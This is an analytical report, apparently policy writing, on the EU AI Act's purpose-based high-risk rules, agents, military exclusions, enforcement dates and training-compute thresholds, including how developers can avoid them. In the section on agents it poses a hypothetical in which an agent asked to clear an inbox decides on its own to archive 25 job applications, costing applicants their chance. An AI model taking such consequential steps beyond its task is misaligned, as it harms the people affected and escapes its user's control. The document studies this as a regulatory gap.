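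The presumption is reasonable when a provider advertises a product for any office task, since sorting job applications is an office task. It is weaker when the provider has only failed to exclude a use. The draft guidelines give weight to whether a use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, but Article 3(12) refers to what the provider intends. The Act also has a separate term for foreseeable misuse. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

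Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system off the high-risk list even though its purpose is on it. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
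- it prepares material for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

None of the conditions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. Adding a person who approves each result does not exempt a system either. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change the system's purpose, although it may help to show that the system's task is only preparatory. Under the Geneva definition, by contrast, a person's choice of the target can put an attack outside the scope of the text.

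The provider judges for itself whether it meets a condition for exemption, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendment, would have abolished this registration to save companies work. Lawmakers sensibly kept it in a shorter form. Without it, the authorities would have no list of the companies that had exempted themselves, and the "null compliance" seen in New York could recur. Authorities can re-examine a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

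Under Article 25, a deployer, importer or other company can become a system's provider after its release. This happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or, even without any technical change, gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

If a firm uploads 300 job applications to a general chatbot and asks it to rank the best 20, the developer's duties for the model stay the same, because they don't depend on how it is used. But ranking applicants is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and the Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply. The European Commission says that scoring or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a person's suitability from personal data is profiling. The use is still high-risk if a manager reads the shortlist and can overrule it.

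What remains is to find the provider of the high-risk system, and that depends on how the chatbot's supplier has described it.

| The supplier's description | Provider of the high-risk system | The employer's role |
|---|---|---|
| It advertises the chatbot for recruitment | The supplier | Deployer |
| It presents the chatbot as useful for almost anything | The supplier, under the draft guidelines | Deployer |
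| It clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials | The employer, under Article 25 | Provider as well as user |

An employer in the third case has to document and test a system that it did not build and cannot open. The original supplier would normally have to help and, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the amended Article 25(2) requires it to provide technical documentation, details of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But a supplier owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The company that knows most about the chatbot can therefore avoid both the main duties and the duty to assist by writing careful exclusions.

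There is a case for this result, because an employer that cannot meet a provider's duties should buy a tool designed for recruitment, whose supplier has accepted those duties. But the rule is hard to enforce, since a manager can paste applications into a chatbot without telling anyone, and the firm may not know that it has become a provider.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper about testing the safety of AI agents, reaches a different conclusion about a similar case. It assigns the provider's duties to the supplier of the general-purpose agent, even if the user started the high-risk use, on the grounds that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. The paper seems to misread the guidelines, because the passage it relies on concerns people who supervise a system's decisions. Article 25 expressly covers a user who changes the purpose. The paper is therefore right about the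 supplier in the second row of the table, but not in the third.

A small change in the request would also change the tool's legal classification. If the firm used a tool only to convert the 300 applications into one format and sort degrees into standard categories, the Commission would consider this preparatory. Asking for a "suitability" column would make the tool high-risk, even with the same model and applications. The purpose test closely matches the harm here, but an inspector would need to see the firm's instructions to the tool to apply it.

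The supervisor may also change. The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over most systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. National authorities supervise the employer, and usually a separate company that built its chatbot on someone else's model.

### Software with both military and civil uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, notes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the exemption applies regardless of who uses the system, so a private contractor can benefit as well as a ministry.

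The Act's military exclusion depends on what a system is supplied or used for. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains how this works for mixed uses. For example, the Act does not apply to a program that follows people in drone video if its maker supplies it only to an army for military use. If the maker also sells it to the police, the maker must comply with the Act, though the army's military use remains outside it. If the police borrow a version made only for the army, the Act applies to their use, and they must make sure that the program complies. If an army buys a civilian version, its military use is outside the Act.

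The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models. The research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions both, which suggests that the drafters would have named models in Article 2(3) if they had meant to exclude them. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to both the public and an army therefore still has duties for that model under the Act. If a European army used Claude, for example, Anthropic would still have to document the model, but the Act would not restrict what the army did with it. It is less clear whether these duties apply to a model made solely for an army, because its developer could rely on another part of Article 2(3), which leaves member states' powers over national security untouched.

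The European Union justifies the exclusion in recital 24 partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. An army's program for proposing targets can therefore fall outside both the Geneva definition and the AI Act, in which case the general law of war and national rules govern it.

### Models that a company keeps for itself

The Act's model duties depend on *placing on the market*, which means supplying a model for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A free download can count. Systems have a second trigger that models lack, *putting into service*, which includes supplying a system for one's own use. An employer that builds its own applicant-ranking program is therefore the provider of a high-risk system even if it never sells a copy.

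Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into a product and sells the product has placed the model on the market. The recital exempts a company from the model duties if it uses its own model only internally, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A bank could train a general model and use it to tidy internal memos without becoming a model provider, but it would lose that exemption if it used the model to decide on loans.

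Recital 97 says that the relevant duties should always apply to the most powerful models. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot override them, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory that runs its strongest model for months on its own research could argue that the model is still in development. The Commission could answer that the model has become essential to the laboratory's commercial products, for example because it writes much of their code. The Act does not clearly settle the question. Yet an unreleased model with internet access could harm people outside the laboratory.

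The Commission has more influence over a company that already sells other models in the EU, because a developer with no products there would have less reason to answer its questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

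### Agents that choose their own tasks

An *AI agent* is a system that can plan and carry out a series of actions, such as searching files or sending messages, with little supervision. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act already covers agents. It notes that an agent typically contains at least a general-purpose model, and it treats agents as AI systems because they usually have some form of interface. The law firm Steptoe likewise notes in *AI Agents* that agents are not a separate category.

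Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat several agents or modules that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, even if each could have qualified for an exemption alone. A supplier could not avoid the rules by having one agent extract data from job applications, a second compare the data with the job description and a third rank the results. This test handles modular software better than Geneva's "operating together", because the listed purpose limits which components count as part of the system.

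*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) agrees that an agent's risk class depends on its field of application, not its architecture. It tells providers to ask what their customers will do with the agent and what other uses they can reasonably foresee. This is practical advice, but a provider of a general agent can foresee almost any office task. Gardhouse and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Rolf Schwartmann and Kai Zenner, had found it unsettled whether the provider's description is decisive or authorities may look at actual use. They welcome the draft guidelines as a clarification, but still think the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries at release, a fairly stable level of risk and people in clearly separate roles.

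Suppose a manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent writes an advertisement, chooses who will see it, searches for candidates, ranks them and sends invitations. The manager never mentioned ranking, but recruitment was plainly the purpose, so the Act can treat this case like the chatbot. Suppose instead that the manager only asks the agent to clear a crowded inbox. The agent finds 40 job applications, decides that 25 look weak and archives them, so 25 people lose their chance of a job. The supplier had excluded recruitment in all its materials, and the manager wasn't thinking about it. Article 25 requires someone to have changed the system's purpose, and it is hard to name anyone who did.

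Holding the manager responsible for whatever the agent does within the task may be fair under employment law, but it would make the manager's firm the provider of a high-risk system because of a step it neither requested nor noticed. If the supplier were held responsible instead, because the step was foreseeable, written exclusions would protect suppliers of agents much less than the draft guidelines suggest, and a supplier would have to stop the agent from evaluating applicants.

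The 2026 amendment contains a model for that second approach. Its new ban covers AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended for this, or by supplying a general one if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The provider's stated purpose is therefore not a defence by itself. A similar test for agents would depend on whether an agent repeatedly evaluates job applicants when given ordinary office tasks, and whether its supplier has done enough to prevent this. Testers could check the agent's behaviour before release. But the test would be harder to apply than the image ban, because archiving a weak application looks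 much like archiving any other email.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, where agents interact and new risks of misalignment arise. In the inbox example, a rule at that layer could require a person's approval before the agent rejects or archives an application. The layer is close to the harm, but responsibility for it may be split between the supplier that writes the software and the customer that connects the tools.

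Even correct classification would leave a problem, because some of the high-risk duties assume that a system has a fixed task. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate a system is, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that there may be no single correct answer to measure against when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance. They also describe how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A regulator would have learned little about how it performed in one office from a test in the other. In November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society, discussed agents as a possible topic for future work, according to Uuk.

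### What applies now and what must wait

The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce the model rules only from 2 August 2026. Chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI since that same day, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

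The high-risk rules start later. They were due to start in August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products, but the amendment, dated 8 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reason was a lack of technical standards on how to comply. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, but the final law has fixed dates.

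According to the European Commission, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. For a chatbot whose supplier regularly replaces the underlying model, the effect of this exemption will depend largely on which updates count as a significant change.

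The 2021 proposal regulated AI by purpose, and lawmakers added rules for models later. The delay has reversed that order. For 16 months, the Commission can fine a developer for poorly documenting its model, while the high-risk duties for a program that ranks job applicants do not yet apply.

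## Setting and counting a training-compute threshold

The heaviest duties in the AI Act's chapter on models usually apply once the total operations used to train a model reach a threshold. The developer calculates this total itself. South Korea uses the same measure, and so did the United States until January 2025. Anyone drafting such a rule must choose the threshold, what happens when a developer reaches it, and which operations to count.

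### Why lawmakers count operations

When governments began to write rules for large language models in 2023, nobody had a reliable test for how dangerous a model would be. But researchers had known since 2020 that a language model's prediction errors fall steadily as training compute rises. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points to a similar link between training compute and scores on standard tests. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so they know before a run starts roughly how many operations it will take. Few organisations can afford the largest runs, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms, and the rules don't need an exemption for them.

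For most language models, a short formula gives the estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training, counting repeats. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

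Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models from 2024 fall on either side of the EU's line of 10^25. The smaller has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used per token, because that count reflects the operations the chips performed. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the smaller parameter count, well below the EU line, but 6.0 × 10^25 with the larger one, well above it.

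A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware use, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 H100 hours at an assumed 50% of peak speed, or roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The two methods use different records, so an inspector can check one result against the other.

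### Five lines with different legal force

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
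| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26, with two further conditions | Risk management, reported to the ministry | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption that the model is among the most capable | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Sign that a model is general-purpose | Not binding |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the training threshold of 10^26 operations by switching to whole-number arithmetic. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of their safety tests, but the order did not restrict training or release. It also set a separate threshold for large computing clusters at 10^20 operations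 per second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26, so by that estimate no released model had crossed the training threshold while the order was in force.

SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties at the same threshold. It would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, a condition meant to release models from the law as computing became cheaper. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have been responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill's duties did not depend on whether anyone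 was using a model in a high-risk setting. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act kept the 10^26 figure but used it to help determine which developers they cover.

South Korea's statute applies safety duties to AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree, currently 10^26 operations. The government can change this number more easily than if it were in the statute. The decree also limits the duties to systems that use the most advanced technology and whose risks could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These conditions make the law less likely to cover systems it shouldn't, but a company can no longer tell from its operation count alone whether the law covers it. The ministry in charge promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

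### What happens at 10^25 in the EU

A model that exceeds the training-compute threshold in Article 51 is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider that releases such a model under a free and open-source licence also loses its exemption from the Act's documentation duties. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

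The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. A provider planning a model like the 405-billion-parameter Llama would therefore have to notify months before the model existed. It would report the estimate to two significant digits and explain how it calculated it.

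When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class. The provider carries the burden of proof and should supply test results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. It has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. It cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. DLA Piper warns that providers may struggle to prove that a model has not developed unexpected abilities and will not do so later.

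The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, the degree of autonomy and the number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can therefore designate a small model that is unusually capable or very widely used, but it has to assemble the evidence itself, which the provider must do for a model above the threshold. From six months after designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

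Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, left Article 51 and its 10^25 threshold unchanged. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced no such list, no designated model and no new threshold. Providers may still have the duties that apply to these models, because a model that crosses 10^25 needs no designation. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to model providers to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

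### The 10^23 guide and the one-third rule

A small company may struggle to judge whether its model is versatile enough to count as general-purpose, so the European Commission combines the 10^23 threshold with a second sign, whether the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, which DLA Piper reports was 10^22. It raised the threshold after finding that the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

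Neither sign is decisive. In the Commission's view, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it produces text, and a model below the figure can qualify if it is unusually versatile. A smaller model can also take more compute to train than a larger one. Among the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the figure, while one with 600 million parameters was trained on far more text, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and falls above it.

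Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Act does not specify when one of them becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission says the change must be significant, and its indicator of significance is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The limit is relative because training a bigger model on the same extra data takes more operations.

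Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit for becoming a provider by modifying it is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24. A hospital group that fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens of medical text uses 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the limit, and does not become a provider. A company that continues training on 10 trillion tokens uses 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and becomes a provider. Its documentation duties cover only the modification. But because it started from Meta's parameters, it must include Meta's computation when it tests the new model against the 10^25 threshold. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, even though neither firm's computation reached 10^25 on its own.

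If a modifier cannot determine or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. This can make the limit much stricter. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, a third of the real figure is about 1.3 × 10^25, while the substitute would be only 3.3 × 10^24. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore increase the legal risk for customers who modify its model.

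The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third test. DLA Piper describes institutions that quickly and materially changed an open-weight model's abilities with a modest data set and far less than a third of the original compute. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a change as significant, but a company that relied on the one-third figure would have little warning.

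### Which operations count

For the 10^25 test, the Commission wants providers to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply this as follows.

| Computation | Counted towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material written by a model) | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
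| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Research experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges | Yes, for every model merged |

The 10^23 test uses a narrower count, which includes only the operations that directly update the model's parameters.

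**Failed runs.** Suppose a training run breaks down on day 40 and the engineers restart it from a copy saved on day 30. The first 30 days count because they shaped the finished model. The guidelines do not discuss this case, but the ten lost days contributed nothing to the parameters, and the exclusion for lessons learnt by staff suggests a developer may leave them out. A developer using the hardware method would have to subtract those days, because its chips were still running.

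In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better ones. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one, because the parameters aren't being adjusted during writing. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model has it write 20 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains it on the best 5 trillion.

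| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Writing the attempts | 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best ones | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.12 × 10^25 |

Without the second step, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24, and the developer would not have to notify the Commission. The guidelines have no separate rule for reinforcement learning. But the attempts are private data that a model generated for training, so the rule on synthetic data most naturally covers them, including those the developer discarded. The Commission should confirm this, because reinforcement learning now makes up a large part of developers' training.

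A developer can merge two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. If each model took 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission's rule assigns the merged model 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold, although the merged model may be hardly better than either of its sources. The rule is over-inclusive here, but the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The guidelines do not settle whether to count a base model's compute once or twice when both models began as copies of it. Counting it once would better match the computation that went into the merged model.

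**Learning after release.** The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life, and expects the developer to keep counting compute. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold with an update of 1.5 × 10^24, and the developer would have two weeks to notify. Updates arguably count even though recital 111 refers to computation before deployment, because each update comes before the updated version is deployed. Answering users' questions does not add to the total. On the most natural reading, neither does saving an assistant's notes about its users, since the parameters stay the same.

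The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, unlike the American chip formula, which multiplies by bit length. It also accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith has therefore complied even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. Some tolerance is unavoidable when the developer must estimate compute before training, but it makes the threshold inexact.

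Nobody outside the company normally checks its training-compute figure. Uuk reported in November 2026 that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell had written to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission already has the power to request information and evaluate models, so it mainly needs staff and technical skill.

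### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) found two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus another 94 that had probably passed that level. By May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that at least 324 models had likely passed it. These totals include models such as early game-playing programs, which the Commission would not call general-purpose.

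OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to reach 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would reach 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projection for 2027 was about 10 models in a cautious scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one.

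Exact training-compute totals for current models are not available, because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or data. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, within a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, based on Anthropic's remarks about its training cost. It estimated Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and labeled that figure "speculative". Outsiders can be fairly confident that both models are above the EU threshold, but they cannot tell whether Opus 4 is above the American and Korean threshold.

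The totals also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 once, because R1 came from further training of V3. The Commission's approach would also count them once, because it treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. A law that counted every released variant separately would cover many more models.

### Whether to raise the EU figure

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, just below the compute used to train GPT-4, covered a handful of models when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could complete a run at the EU threshold in less than a day.

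The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's risks, also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, based on an internal note, that the Commission planned to review the threshold that year, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and tens more models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model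 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

The wording of the Act supports a higher threshold because it defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that no longer fit the definition. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.6 times a year. A threshold that rose at that rate from 10^25 in 2023 would have reached about 10^27 by 2026. Providers of older or weaker models can try to rebut the presumption, but they must each prepare a case and comply in the meantime, and the Commission's staff must read every case.

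The Act's purpose weighs against raising the threshold. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. Developers have also learned to get more capability from each operation, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is likely to be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, it would have to designate any dangerous model below that level individually and justify each designation.

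Much of this conflict arises because the Act attaches every duty to one number. A low threshold would suit notification, which takes little work, and a higher one would suit risk assessment, which takes much more. A delegated act can only adjust the thresholds and add other indicators of capability, so the EU would have to amend the Act again to separate the duty to notify from the heavier duties.

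## How training-compute thresholds are avoided and what they miss

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. To avoid the rules, it could cut the run to 9 × 10^24 FLOP and recover the lost ability with a method that the law does not count. Another developer might use the same method only because it is cheaper. The second case is an example of drift, in which methods improve and training compute becomes a weaker proxy for what a model can do. Fines and broader counting rules can deter deliberate avoidance, but the remedy for drift is a different threshold or trigger.

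An official who sees only the finished model often cannot tell which of the two has happened. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that startups, universities and most Chinese companies already have good reasons to use less computation, and that a threshold gives them another. The largest developers had a different reason to look for new methods. *Pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, needs more and more data. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens. Leading models in early 2025 used only around 15 trillion, but several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest, larger runs.

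### More computation for each answer

A developer can leave training unchanged and use more compute at inference. The model reasons longer before it answers, or it writes many answers and a program picks the best. Neither method adds to the training compute total.

OpenAI's o1-mini, released with o1 in September 2024, was an early sign that a highly capable model could escape a training-compute threshold. It was far smaller than o1 but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

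Increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance about as much as increasing pretraining three to ten times, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that, on a mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts matched the gain from five times the training compute. On a coding test, using a thousand times the inference compute matched the gain from more than a hundred times the training compute. Most abilities level off at 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute, but mathematics and coding keep improving up to 100,000 times or more.

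These exchange rates come largely from a 2023 study by Epoch AI, so they predate reasoning models. Developers have since found ways to postpone the plateau. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini.

In his range, each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, gets 10,000 times more inference compute, which is four tenfold increases. At the low rate (3^4 = 81), it performs like a model trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and at the high rate like one trained with 10^28. Even the low figure is well above the EU threshold, provided that the gains continue that far on the task.

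Cost limits this route only for some users. If an ordinary answer costs one cent to produce, 10,000 times the computation costs $100. No company could afford that for every question to a free chatbot, but someone who needs a single working attack might pay it. Ord expects very large increases in computation to appear first on a small number of important tasks.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra inference compute into training compute and adding it to the total. They take 10^11 operations as the normal inference compute of a model trained with 10^24. An operator who used 10^14 would be using 1,000 times the normal amount. They treat this as a hundredfold increase in training compute, so the model would count as if it had been trained with 10^26. But the operator chooses how much inference compute to use, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and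 above it for another, and the developer of an open-weight model would not know how much anyone was using.

Ord describes a simpler version, with a lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 for models that their developers have trained to reason at length. Nearly all frontier companies had adopted that technique by 2025, so the lower threshold would usually be the one that applied to their models.

Training records don't show how much a model's capabilities improve with extra compute at inference. A regulator could detect these gains by testing the model with large amounts of inference compute, and the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Cloud companies could also watch for unusually heavy use. This is harder than monitoring training, because a training customer books thousands of chips for weeks while an inference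 customer may send millions of small automated requests, and inspecting those requests intrudes on users' privacy.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or block inference. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. But the ratings assume a cooperative operator and a user of modest skill, and none of the twenty methods is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are also based on evidence about four commercial suppliers, so they do not show what a regulator could do about a model on someone's own computer.

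### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pretraining. They argued that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, and that the largest ordinary case they knew of took about 14%. Many companies also fine-tune the same model, and asking each to measure and report again would be a heavy burden.

Post-training's share of training compute grew quickly. By mid-2025, industry observers were reporting that it took 10 to 20% of the total, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and Ord puts the post-training at roughly 10^26 FLOP. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed about half of that model's training compute. It would also let a developer avoid a threshold by using 8 × 10^24 FLOP on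 each stage and reporting 8 × 10^24 instead of 1.6 × 10^25. The EU prevents this by counting both stages.

Even when regulators count all post-training compute, the total can understate a model's ability, because an operation in post-training can add more ability than one in pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. If a model is pretrained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and post-training adds 1%, the official total rises to only 3.03 × 10^24, but the model may perform like one pretrained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25.

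At large scale, by contrast, a lot of post-training compute can add little capability. Grok 4's enormous post-training run did not seem to improve it much, which Ord thinks may reflect the inefficiency of reinforcement learning in frontier models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to reason at length can take very little compute. Both observations fit a pattern in which a little reinforcement learning teaches a model to use more inference compute, and further gains require much more training. A single compute total does not separate the small, productive part of this training from the rest.

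A developer could also improve a model in several steps, each too small to count as retraining. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or in total over several. They derive this figure from the data behind a well-known scaling law. In that data, the smallest improvement in prediction error that can be distinguished from random variation is about 2%, which takes 14.4% more training compute. Their threshold is stricter than the European Commission's one-third test for modifications. But they also cite a technique that greatly improved a model using between 0.1% and 1% of its original training compute, which their rule would have missed.

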